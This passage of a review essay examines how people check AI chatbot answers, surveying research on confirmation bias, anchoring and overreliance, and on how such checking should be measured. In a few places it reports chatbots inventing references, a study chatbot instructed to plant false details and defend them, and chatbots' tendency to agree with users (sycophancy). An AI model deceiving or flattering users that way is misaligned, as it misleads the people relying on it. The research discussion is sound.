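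The rule also doesn't depend on how good the test was. Suppose a pathologist enters a diagnosis and then looks for a feature that nearly every patient with that disease has. Its absence would have refuted the diagnosis. If the feature is there, the program counts the case as confirmation bias when the diagnosis is wrong but not when it is right, even though the pathologist did the same thing.

For a similar reason, the study cannot show how much harm the biases did. At least one bias appeared in about half of the misdiagnosed cases, but most of the rules can detect a bias only when the diagnosis was wrong, so the link between bias and error is partly built in. The rules are better at describing the order of a person's actions. They apply in the same way to every case, do not depend on anyone's memory, and can detect that a person stopped without looking further. For AI answers, a similar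 program could find every case in which someone accepted an answer immediately after finding the first page that agreed with it.

### Why the ratio of tests misleads

In the classic measure of strategy, Wason divided the number of triples that clashed with a student's earlier reasons by the number that agreed with them. Researchers have since used a similar ratio on language models. For a person checking an AI answer, the ratio would be negative tests divided by positive tests, with a low ratio taken as a sign of confirmation bias.

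The ratio is easy to calculate, but it counts every positive test as an attempt to confirm, even when the test could have refuted the answer. If a chatbot gives eight references and a checker looks up all eight, she has made eight positive tests and no negative ones. Her ratio is 0, the lowest possible, even if she finds that every reference is made up. Klayman and Ha made the same objection to the usual reading of Wason's experiment.

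A high ratio can mislead as well. Suppose one of Wason's students drops the guess "up by two" in favour of "up by equal steps" and tries 2, 6, 10. The triple doesn't fit her earlier guess, so it raises her ratio, but it is a positive test of the guess she now holds. The ratio therefore partly measures how often people change their minds. Changing their minds may well help them find the rule, but it is different from choosing a test that could refute their current guess.

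### Planting a known error

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance what is wrong with an answer, so researchers plant errors. Liu and colleagues had their chatbot insert 11 false details into a summary of a science article and 20, such as wrong admission prices, into travel advice for Copenhagen. They scored overreliance in these two tasks as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final text.

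That score still measures only the outcome. If an error remains, the person may not have checked, may have looked in the wrong place, or may have found the right price and misread it. If the error is gone, they may have dropped that museum because it didn't interest them. The researchers had also told the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it "Are you sure?" was unlikely to expose one, though a log would record another question and more time spent.

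A better measure is the chance that the chosen check would have exposed the planted error. Researchers could estimate it by having people who do not know about the error run the same check and counting how many find it.

In an invented example, a chatbot lists five of a city's 20 museums as open on Mondays. The researchers have planted one error, the Maritime Museum, which is on the list but closed that day. In a trial, 90% of people who looked up the museum's opening hours on its own website noticed this. Only 10% did so from a typical travel article about Mondays in the city. Three checkers then make four checks each:

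- Marta reads three travel articles that recommend museums for a Monday, and looks up the hours of one museum that is not on the list.
- Tom looks up the hours of three museums that are not on the list and one that is, the Art Museum, which really is open.
- Yusuf looks up the hours of four museums on the list, including the Maritime Museum.

| Checker | Minutes spent | Negative tests ÷ positive tests | Chance of exposing the error |
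|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 24 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 27% |
| Tom | 12 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | 0% |
| Yusuf | 6 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 | 90% |

Marta's figure comes from the chance that none of the three articles helps her, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. This assumes that the articles are independent. If they were copied from one another, reading three would be little better than reading one.

Marta ranks first by time, followed by Tom and then Yusuf. Tom ranks first by the ratio, followed by Marta and then Yusuf. Yusuf comes last on both of these usual measures, although he is by far the most likely to find the mistake, followed by Marta and then Tom.

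But one error is not enough to judge a strategy. Suppose the chatbot had left out one museum that opens on Mondays. If Tom picked his three unlisted museums at random, he would have a 3 in 15 chance of including it, and so about an 18% chance of finding the error, while Yusuf would have no chance. A study therefore needs several errors of different kinds. These should be in different answers, because a person who finds one mistake may become suspicious of the rest of the page.

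A study also needs to include answers with no errors. Someone who reads only complaints about chatbots will find a reason to doubt every answer, right or wrong. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing both how often a check exposes a wrong answer and how often the same check makes a right answer look wrong.

### How often studies record what people checked

Recent reviews suggest that studies rarely report which claims people checked or what they expected to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI systems, most of which included errors in the AI's output. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. The outcomes listed for the six verification studies include whether people corrected the AI's text and whether they chose to look an answer up. None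 of the entries mentions which claims people checked or what they expected to find, but the entries are one-line summaries, and the studies themselves may have recorded more.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues point out that many experiments try to make people more sceptical or more inclined to verify, but measure only whether people relied on the answer. If reliance falls, the experimenters assume that checking improved, but people may simply have become more reluctant to accept anything. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempts to verify separately from successful ones.

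The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed show the same gap. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance, and eight measured how often people switched to the AI's answer. All of these measures come from comparing people's decisions with the AI's advice and the correct answer. None of these measures would change if a person had consulted a different source but reached the same decision. In 20 of the experiments, people gave their own decision before seeing the advice, which shows what they believed beforehand but not what they expected a particular check to reveal.

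Questionnaires have been only partly tested against behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, singles out a 13-item scale of critical thinking developed with 1,341 people. Those who scored higher judged claims more accurately in the GPT-4o fact-checking task. They also reported verifying more often and in more ways, but because this was self-reported, their accuracy could reflect either better checks or simply more knowledge.

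*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a protocol for such experiments in which researchers log search queries, the sources people open and the evidence they inspect, and note whether checking was required or voluntary. It also warns against treating what people did during a check as proof of what improved their judgment, unless the experiment assigned that behaviour at random. For example, patients who look for verapamil in an interaction table may also know more about medicines, which could explain any difference in their judgment.

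## Do people checking AI answers look mainly for agreement?

Some probably do, but researchers have rarely watched them do it. In the experiment closest to this question, people became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research meant to test them. The researchers took this as a sign of confirmation bias. They may be right, but misleading web pages or not knowing which point to check could have the same effect. Other studies show that many people don't check at all, which is a different problem.

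### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 UK freelancers 48 hard questions, each with two possible answers. The questions were split evenly among contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few participants had worked or trained in law or medicine. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into Google. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 supplied an answer to every question and got 36 right.

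For each question, participants first used a slider to rate how likely each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted the slider. After about 20 minutes of web research, without chatbots, they adjusted it a final time. The change between the last two settings shows how the research affected their confidence, separately from the effect of reading the answer.

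Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test that answer. The researchers expected this to improve accuracy, but participants with the questions got 73% right and those without got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment ran in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, those who had the research questions scored 72%, against 74% for those who didn't. They also gave the right answers lower odds, typically about 2.9 to 1 compared with 3.8 to 1. In the second wave, with 39 people, the scores were 75% and 74%, again close enough for the difference to be chance. The researchers had changed the pay and some of the instructions between waves, which might explain why the disadvantage disappeared, but a disadvantage is also harder to detect with fewer people.

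Experts in each field judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 had written for its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had labelled high priority, the average was 55%. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful question, but only 4 of the 18 questions for Lojban were useful.

One of the Lojban items shows how a reasonable-looking check can be worthless. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Two of GPT-4's six research questions were about phrases that appear in both translations. The answers to those questions could not favour either translation, so the check had a likelihood ratio of 1. Looking up *klaku* and *krixa* would have been much more useful.

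### What the research added to accuracy

Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without checking would have scored 75%, slightly more than the average participant scored after hours of research. Participants may still have rejected many answers, because a person who caught nine wrong answers but rejected ten right ones would score 35 out of 48, or 73%, the same as a person who caught no wrong answers and rejected one right one. But participants who had the research questions did no better than the others on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, where the help should have mattered most.

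An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI output and got 73% right. People who had both GPT-4's answers and the web therefore did no better than people who had only the web, or than GPT-4 alone.

The ten people's scores varied far more, though, than those of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 clustered around GPT-4's own 75%, as one would expect if most of them relied on the same answers. But the ten were not part of the randomised experiment, and such a small group allows only a rough comparison.

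### Does growing confidence show confirmation bias?

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This happened in both groups and both waves. In the second wave, participants earned $17.50 for completing it plus $15 for each question they got right, so they had a good reason to look for mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. This is plausible because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, an answer about whether a court would admit a statement as evidence might define hearsay correctly, list several real exceptions, and then misapply one of them. Someone who looks up the definition and the exceptions will find that they are correct, and may believe the conclusion too.

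The rise in confidence is stronger evidence of a mistake than it may seem, because even a poor check should make people less sure of wrong answers on average. In the earlier example, 70 out of 100 wrong answers pass Check A, the search for a web page that agrees. Someone who starts out 75% sure of each answer and interprets the results correctly will end up 80% sure of the 70 that pass and 33% sure of the 30 that fail, an average of 66%. With Check B, the good reference work, the average falls to 40%.

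Choosing weak checks therefore can't explain the rise on its own. Either people gave too much weight to what they found, or the material on these 12 questions was unusually misleading.

The participants' written explanations give some support to the idea that they gave weak evidence too much weight. They often said they became more confident because they had found nothing against the answer. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. But finding no objection is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one that existed, and a non-expert with 20 minutes could easily miss one in a question about surgery or evidence law.

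Other explanations don't fit so well. One participant worked through GPT-4's research questions, reasoning that if one result didn't match, "it could be a wrong answer". This participant planned to look for a mismatch, but the checks didn't expose the error. Another participant couldn't settle a legal question and leaned towards GPT-4 because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a sensible reason to accept an answer from a system that is usually right, but it was just as good a reason before the research. These quotations don't show how common each way of thinking was, because the researchers chose them as clear examples of growing confidence in wrong answers.

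Participants also seem to have noticed some errors, since by the end of their research they had moved less towards GPT-4's answers when these were wrong than when they were right. In the group without research questions, if the odds people gave to a wrong answer doubled, the odds they gave to a right one would roughly quadruple. So people did not simply become surer of every answer to the same degree, though they could still have had a milder bias. The research questions narrowed this gap, because participants who received them moved just as far towards wrong answers but less far towards right ones.

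Participants' research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option, but this isn't evidence that they checked the answers well. GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so becoming surer of whatever it said would also have raised those odds on average.

The instructions may also have contributed. In the first wave, participants who reached a conclusion early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking the remaining claims in GPT-4's answer. This would lead them to the true details of a wrong answer even if they had no wish to confirm it. Participants in the second wave could stop early, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

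Misleading pages are harder to rule out. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) chose questions on which the web is confusing, and had their chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. One question was which non-primates were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in 2001 and Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became more famous and several sources wrongly call it the first. Someone with no preference for any answer could search for "first non-primate mirror self-recognition" and still conclude that it was elephants. The wrong answers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment may have had similar support, particularly if the material that participants later found had also caused GPT-4's errors.

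These findings are reasonable evidence that people overestimated how much their research had confirmed, but weak evidence that they went looking for agreement. Recchia and colleagues could be right even if every search was fair, because confirmation bias also covers how people interpret what they find.

### What the recordings would have to show

The participants recorded their screens while they researched, and these recordings could be used for a better test. The instructions also asked participants to move the slider during the research if they learned something that made them substantially more or less sure, so that the video would show "at exactly what point" this happened. Where people followed this instruction, a recording can link a change of mind to a particular page.

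Recchia and colleagues based their argument about confirmation bias on the slider settings and written explanations, not on the recordings. They converted 72 of the recordings, from the two highest scorers among the ten people without AI, into text and trained GPT-4o on it, hoping that it would learn to research questions in the same way. The training did not improve its accuracy.

The recordings would support the claim that people looked for agreement if they showed the signs of a confirmatory strategy described earlier, such as people searching mainly for the option GPT-4 chose. Together with the slider, they could also reveal biased interpretation if people became more confident after confirming a detail that would be true whichever option was right, or lost little confidence after reading a page that contradicted GPT-4.

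Researchers could separate bias from misleading material by giving the same pages to people who have not seen GPT-4's answer. If those people also came to favour the wrong option, the pages would be at least part of the cause. The ten people without AI already provide a rough comparison, since they researched the same questions.

The published sample of a recording shows that such an analysis is feasible. A participant working on the funeral sentence types "lojban klaku krixa" into Google and then opens a dictionary entry for *krixa*. The query contains both words that the choice depends on and favours neither. This is only one search, but it shows that the recordings capture the wording of queries and the order in which people opened pages.

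### People who don't check at all

Recchia and colleagues paid their participants to do research and required them to record it. In everyday use, people can accept an AI's answer without checking it, and many do. This needs to be distinguished from checking only for confirmation, because both can lead people to accept a wrong answer. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong answer and 70 of them accept it. If all 100 checked, then 70% of the checks failed to expose the error. If 50 of those who accepted it never checked, then only 20 of the 50 checks failed, or 40%. Advice about where to look could help the people whose checks failed, but not those who don't intend to check.

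Yazan and colleagues measured this more directly than most studies. They asked 199 people six questions with four options each, and showed them a GPT-4.1 chatbot's answer to each question. Three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. A button next to the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension logged the address of every page they visited.

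Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. About 13% sent no message to the chatbot, visited no web page and opened no other AI tool. People were about as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Whether they checked depended most on the person, and people who said they trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. But they answered the questions about trust after the task, so their experience with this chatbot may have influenced their answers.

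People were more likely to visit ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. They were also more likely to reject its answers, whether those were wrong or right, so this judgment was only partly useful.

The share of people who never check is probably higher outside this experiment. Yazan and colleagues excluded participants who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, assuming they had not made a real effort. Many others gave up when they learned they had to install the extension. But the log may also have missed some checks, because some participants may have avoided the tracking by using a separate browser window.

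The experiment provides less evidence about how people checked, because the extension recorded which pages they visited but not what they read there. Yazan and colleagues argue that people treated a single agreeing source as enough. They point out that many participants described looking for agreement between sources, and that visiting a greater number of ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy.

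But careful checkers also look for agreement between independent sources. Some participants said they preferred the search results when several contradicted the chatbot, as someone open to finding an error would. Extra pages may also have helped little because the researchers had chosen questions that many pages get wrong.

Two details suggest that participants were not just looking for agreement. The search button looked up the original question, so its results did not depend on the chatbot's answer. The chatbot also linked to its sources, which would have been the easiest place to find agreement, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. People who skipped the sources also missed a chance to check the answer, because a chatbot's sources don't always support its claims.

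Some errors in the experiment may also have arisen after the search. About half of the participants had a chatbot with a warm style, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" They were about as likely to check its answers as the others, but they agreed with wrong answers more often. If the effect is real, the friendly tone influenced how people weighed the chatbot against other sources. The evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from one of many statistical tests and the warm style made no clear difference to how many questions people got right.

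### When only acceptance is measured

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and either accepted the figures an AI system had extracted from them or flagged them as wrong. Some participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one. They flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than participants who only had to flag errors.

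There are at least two explanations for this. People may have noticed an error and let it pass to avoid the typing, or they may have looked less carefully because finding an error would mean more work. The extra step changed how they checked only in the second case, and a record of acceptances does not show which happened. Both explanations require only that people had a reason to prefer the verdict that took less effort, not that they believed the AI or wanted it to be right.

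The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which some of them had reported in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics may have compared more figures with the table, or compared them more carefully. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and it didn't matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

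This task is also poorly suited to detecting confirmatory searching. Participants already had the evidence, so they didn't have to choose a source or think of a query. Comparing the AI's figure with the correct cell of the table would normally expose an error, whatever the person hoped to find. People may therefore have accepted many of the errors because they skipped or rushed the check.

Even records of what people asked an AI can be ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered factual exam questions with help from a language model that predates ChatGPT. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

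Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. A person and a model together could then outperform either alone, even if the person never tested the model's claims. But people may also have asked the model more about the questions they found hardest, so the figures don't show that asking more did any harm.

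### Watching people verify their own work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed how 16 academic researchers checked AI output while spending half an hour on something they already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding literature, summarising a paper or learning about a topic. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and others used tools such as Gemini and Perplexity. The participants thought aloud while their screens were recorded, and were then interviewed. They did not know until afterwards that the study was about verification, so they had less reason to check more than usual.

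This design can show which claims people check or let pass, and why. Visani Scozzi and colleagues identified seven factors that influenced whether people verified an answer. They also distinguished between checking that a source is authentic and checking that it has authority. Both checks are worthwhile, but neither is enough, because a reference can be a real article by a respected author and still not contain what the chatbot attributes to it. A wrong answer could easily pass if someone only confirms that the article exists.

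That kind of mismatch was a problem for the participants, since the researchers found that the chatbots' answers were not always faithful to their sources. Checking was also harder because the chatbots didn't make clear which sources they had used. No Gemini user tried its built-in function for double-checking an answer.

Hugie and colleagues also watched people check real work. One biologist attributed oversized cells to the tissue, which is closer to direct evidence of biased interpretation than anything in the larger experiments, but this is a single case.

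The table grades the studies by how much they reveal about strategy.

| Study | AI system | What the researchers recorded | Evidence about strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | GPT-4 | Confidence before and after research, written explanations, screen recordings | Inferred from confidence and explanations |
| Yazan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Pages visited, messages to the chatbot, final answers | Checking observed, strategy inferred |
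| *Bias in the Loop* | A system that extracts figures from reports | Whether people accepted or flagged each figure | Only acceptance measured |
| Visani Scozzi and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and others | Screens, spoken thoughts, interviews | Observed in 16 people |
| Hugie and colleagues | Claude Science | Screens, spoken thoughts, questionnaire | Observed in ten people |

The two studies that observed strategy are too small to show how common any strategy is. Their participants also worked on real tasks without planted errors, so it is often unclear whether a different check would have found something wrong. The experiments with known errors show which answers people accepted but little about what they were looking for. The screen recordings from Recchia and colleagues' experiment could provide some of the missing evidence, since they show people researching answers that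 the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

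## Does seeing the AI's answer first, or already having a view, change the check?

Seeing the AI's answer first and already having a view probably both change the final judgment. People who see an AI's answer before forming their own view tend to end up closer to it. People who already have a view accept an AI's answer more readily when it agrees with them, which can be reasonable. But most of the experiments recorded only what people decided, so there is little evidence that the check itself changed.

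### How a suggested value affects what comes to mind

In a 1974 experiment on anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than an arbitrary number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who started with a high number gave higher estimates.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the suggested number and adjust it until they reach a value that seems acceptable. Someone who believes the true figure lies between 20% and 40% would come down from 65% and stop at about 40%, or go up from 10% and stop at about 20%. This account is called *insufficient adjustment* because people stop at the near edge of the range instead of looking for the most likely value within it.

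Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that this account doesn't easily explain the effect of numbers that were already plausible. In an earlier experiment on house prices, figures between $65,900 and $83,900 shifted people's estimates for a house listed at $74,900. All were believable, so it isn't clear why anyone would start adjusting, or where they would stop.

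Their own explanation is *selective accessibility*. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is 3,000 miles long and considers whether that fits what they know. They might think of the distance from the north of the United States to the south. If the suggested number is 200 miles instead, they might think only of Louisiana. These facts are still fresh in their mind when they make an estimate, so the estimate moves towards the suggested number.

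An AI's answer could have the same effect. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot what his roof repair should cost, and it says £9,000. He wonders whether it could be that much, and thinks of scaffolding, slate and his neighbour's large bill. If the chatbot had said £3,000, he might have thought of a dozen loose tiles and two days' work. Either way, he has done a positive test in his head before looking anything up. The test is weak because he can remember something that fits almost any plausible number. If Strack and Mussweiler are right, anchoring works through a confirmatory strategy.

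They tested part of this account with 32 students in the cafeteria of the University of Würzburg. Each student answered two questions about either the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. For example, some first said whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others compared it with 25 metres. Half then estimated the same dimension, and the other half a different one, such as the gate's width. In the instructions, the researchers said they had picked the numbers at random.

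When both questions were about the same dimension, students who saw the high number gave estimates 1.75 standard deviations above those of students who saw the low one. When the second question was about a different dimension, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. The effect seems to depend on what people thought about while making the comparison, since facts about a building's height help little in judging its width. If the number had simply stayed in people's minds, it should have affected both estimates.

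This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred what came to mind from the final estimates, and each group had only eight students. The result also fits insufficient adjustment, since someone estimating a width has no reason to start from a height. Both processes may occur. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* cites earlier work suggesting that people adjust more from numbers they come up with themselves, while selective accessibility matters more for numbers someone else supplies. An AI's answer is the second kind. If it brings one-sided facts to mind, thinking of reasons against it should reduce its influence. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found this with other suggested numbers in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*.

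### Can a study tell anchoring from confirmation bias?

Anchoring and confirmation bias can lead to the same final judgment. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) discuss an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. A patient's suggestion of a serious illness influenced the doctors' diagnoses. The suggestion may have shifted their first impression, which would be anchoring, or given them a hypothesis that they then tried to support, which would be confirmation bias. The results don't distinguish between the two because the researchers did not ask what the doctors suspected before they read the suggestion.

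Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with five groups. Two would see a neutral detail, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and two would see a meaningful one, such as a diagnosis that the patient suggests. In each pair, one group would write down its own hypotheses before seeing the detail and the other afterwards. The fifth group would see neither detail. They also recommend letting doctors request tests and further information, and recording these requests. If a doctor mainly requests tests that could support the suggested illness, and few that could rule it out, that is direct evidence of confirmation bias.

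The record of requests is probably the more useful part. The number 47 might raise a numerical estimate, but it doesn't point to any particular illness, so the neutral groups would have to estimate something like a probability. Comparing hypotheses written before and after a suggestion can show that the suggestion changed people's minds, but not how.

Martínez and Martínez's sharp distinction between the two biases also depends on their assumption that anchoring works through insufficient adjustment. If Strack and Mussweiler are right, anchoring involves a one-sided search too, but of memory. A log can record which sources someone opens, but not that search.

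A study could show half of the participants an AI's answer before they choose sources for checking it, and the other half afterwards. If the first half chose sources less likely to expose a wrong answer, then seeing the answer first changed how they checked it. If both halves chose equally good sources but the first half still accepted more wrong answers, then seeing the answer first changed how people read or weighed the evidence.

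### Showing the AI's suggestion early or late

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own, but did not measure search. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI system combined eight neural networks and flagged every finding it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's output and could revise.

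Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately, and on 89% when they saw it after making their own diagnosis. The difference looks small partly because most of the possible findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI had flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% of the time if they had decided first.

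The effect is clearer around the 60% threshold at which the AI flagged a finding. A finding rated at 59% is much like one rated at 60%, but only the second was flagged. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for the others. The early flags seem to have influenced radiologists beyond the evidence in the X-ray, mostly for less serious findings. Order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care.

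The AI's flags influenced people whether the flags were right or wrong. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to agree most, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output at once were correct 96% of the time, and those who decided first were correct 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its output at once were correct 62% of the time, and those who decided first 66%.

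Deciding first had a cost as well. The eight radiologists who did so made 10,560 diagnoses and revised only 70 of them. Even where the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, they changed it only about 5% of the time. This might look like healthy independence, but it was usually a mistake. Each finding was either present or absent, so in every disagreement one side had to be right. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they still disagreed on 11% at the end. For those figures to fit together, the AI must have been right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. (The correct answer here was the majority view of at least ten other radiologists, and the researchers had deliberately chosen X-rays that divided them.)

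The closest measure of checking was a question asking radiologists whether they would want a colleague's second opinion. They wanted one for about 1% of findings. When they disagreed with the AI, those who had decided before seeing its answer were less likely to want one. Committing to a diagnosis may have made them less inclined to check it, though they were only saying what they would do. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray, and nobody recorded which parts they examined.

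The study also included few radiologists, and experiments with lay people have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues mention one experiment in which deciding first slightly improved predictions, another in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and an earlier one of their own in which the order made no detectable difference.

Other radiology experiments kept the order the same and varied whether the suggestion was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

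| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists assessed 20 brain scans twice, once without AI and once with an AI tool that marked suspected aneurysms. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it did not change. But each level of experience had only three readers.

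Both experiments measured only final ratings, not how carefully people looked. The same is true of *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging experiment with trainee radiologists. The researchers recorded *automation bias*, meaning too much reliance on automated advice, whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That would include a trainee who examined the images thoroughly and made the same mistake independently.

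A 2026 mammography experiment, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, gives slightly more direct evidence of how people check. Trainee radiologists rated each case, reassessed it after seeing the AI's output, and gave a reason for any change. Their reasons for changing a rating were split about equally: the AI had pointed out something they had missed, they trusted it more than their own first judgment, or something else. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. So, by their own account, the AI's output sometimes led the trainees to look again and sometimes only reassured them.

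### Is it easier to refute someone else's idea?

Checking an AI's answer means testing someone else's idea. In *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, Cowley and Byrne (2005) used Wason's number triples to study whether people find it easier to test someone else's idea than their own. Participants tested a guess by an imaginary person called Peter. Before learning the result for each triple, they wrote down whether it fitted Peter's guess and whether they expected it to fit the experimenter's rule.

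The first experiment had 64 participants in four groups of 16. Peter's guess was either "even numbers ascending in twos", which was wrong, or "any ascending numbers", which was right. Only some participants knew the real rule. Cowley and Byrne counted a triple as a serious attempt to refute the guess if it did not fit the guess but the participant expected it to fit the real rule.

| Peter's guess | Attempts to refute it by people who knew the rule | Attempts by people who did not |
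|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90% of triples | 22% of triples |
| Right | 0% | 6% |

The 90% shows that people understand what a counterexample is and can produce one on purpose. But they already knew the real rule and that Peter's guess was poor, so they only had to write down a triple they knew would refute it. People without this knowledge tried to refute a guess about a quarter as often.

In the second experiment, 32 participants all tested the same wrong guess, and none knew the rule. Half were told it was Peter's guess and half that it was their own. Attempts to refute the guess made up 32% of triples in the Peter group and 7% in the other, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in their conclusions, as ten of the 16 people testing Peter's guess rejected it, compared with four of the 16 testing their "own". The evidence that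 people give up someone else's idea more readily is therefore firmer than the evidence that they test it harder. The effect might be larger for ideas people had actually thought of themselves, since these participants were only told the guess was theirs.

Cowley and Byrne's measure also leaves out some good tests. If a participant tries 23, 25, 27, expecting a "no" because the numbers are odd, Cowley and Byrne would count this as an attempt to confirm. But the experimenter will say "yes", which refutes Peter's guess. Similarly, a patient who looks for verapamil in an interaction list, fully expecting not to find it, has made a strong check. Counting every triple that broke the guess, whatever people expected, gives shares in the second experiment of 46% for Peter's guess and 24% for people's own. Not all of these triples would have exposed the error, though, since one like 6, 4, 2 breaks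 both the guess and the rule.

*Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test* (Cowley-Cunningham, 2015) reports that, in later experiments, people found it easier to falsify hypotheses when competing with an opponent, and that considering an alternative hypothesis helped them find the rule.

An AI's answer is someone else's idea, like Peter's guess, but people usually ask an AI because they expect it to be right. Cowley and Byrne's participants had no track record for Peter. Someone whose chatbot has been right 20 times in a row is closer to the group who knew that Peter's guess was right, and that group never tried to refute it. The advantage of checking someone else's idea may therefore be small when the AI has a good reputation and larger when people distrust it. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same answer while varying whether it seems to come from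 a reliable AI, an unreliable one or the participants themselves.

An AI's answer can also feel like the user's own. If a patient already thinks two medicines are safe together and the chatbot agrees, rejecting its answer means rejecting her own. Her wording may even have prompted that answer, since chatbots tend to agree with what users say or imply (sycophancy).

### When agreement is a good reason to believe an answer

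People accept AI advice more readily when it matches their own view. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnoses, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed. The experiment did not measure whether participants looked for evidence about the recommendations.

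Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased person would do the same. Suppose a doctor thinks one diagnosis is 60% likely and two others are 20% likely each. An AI system is right 75% of the time whatever the true diagnosis, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs should change as follows.

| | AI agrees with her | AI names another diagnosis |
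|---|---|---|
| Belief in her first diagnosis | Rises from 60% to 90% | Falls from 60% to 30% |
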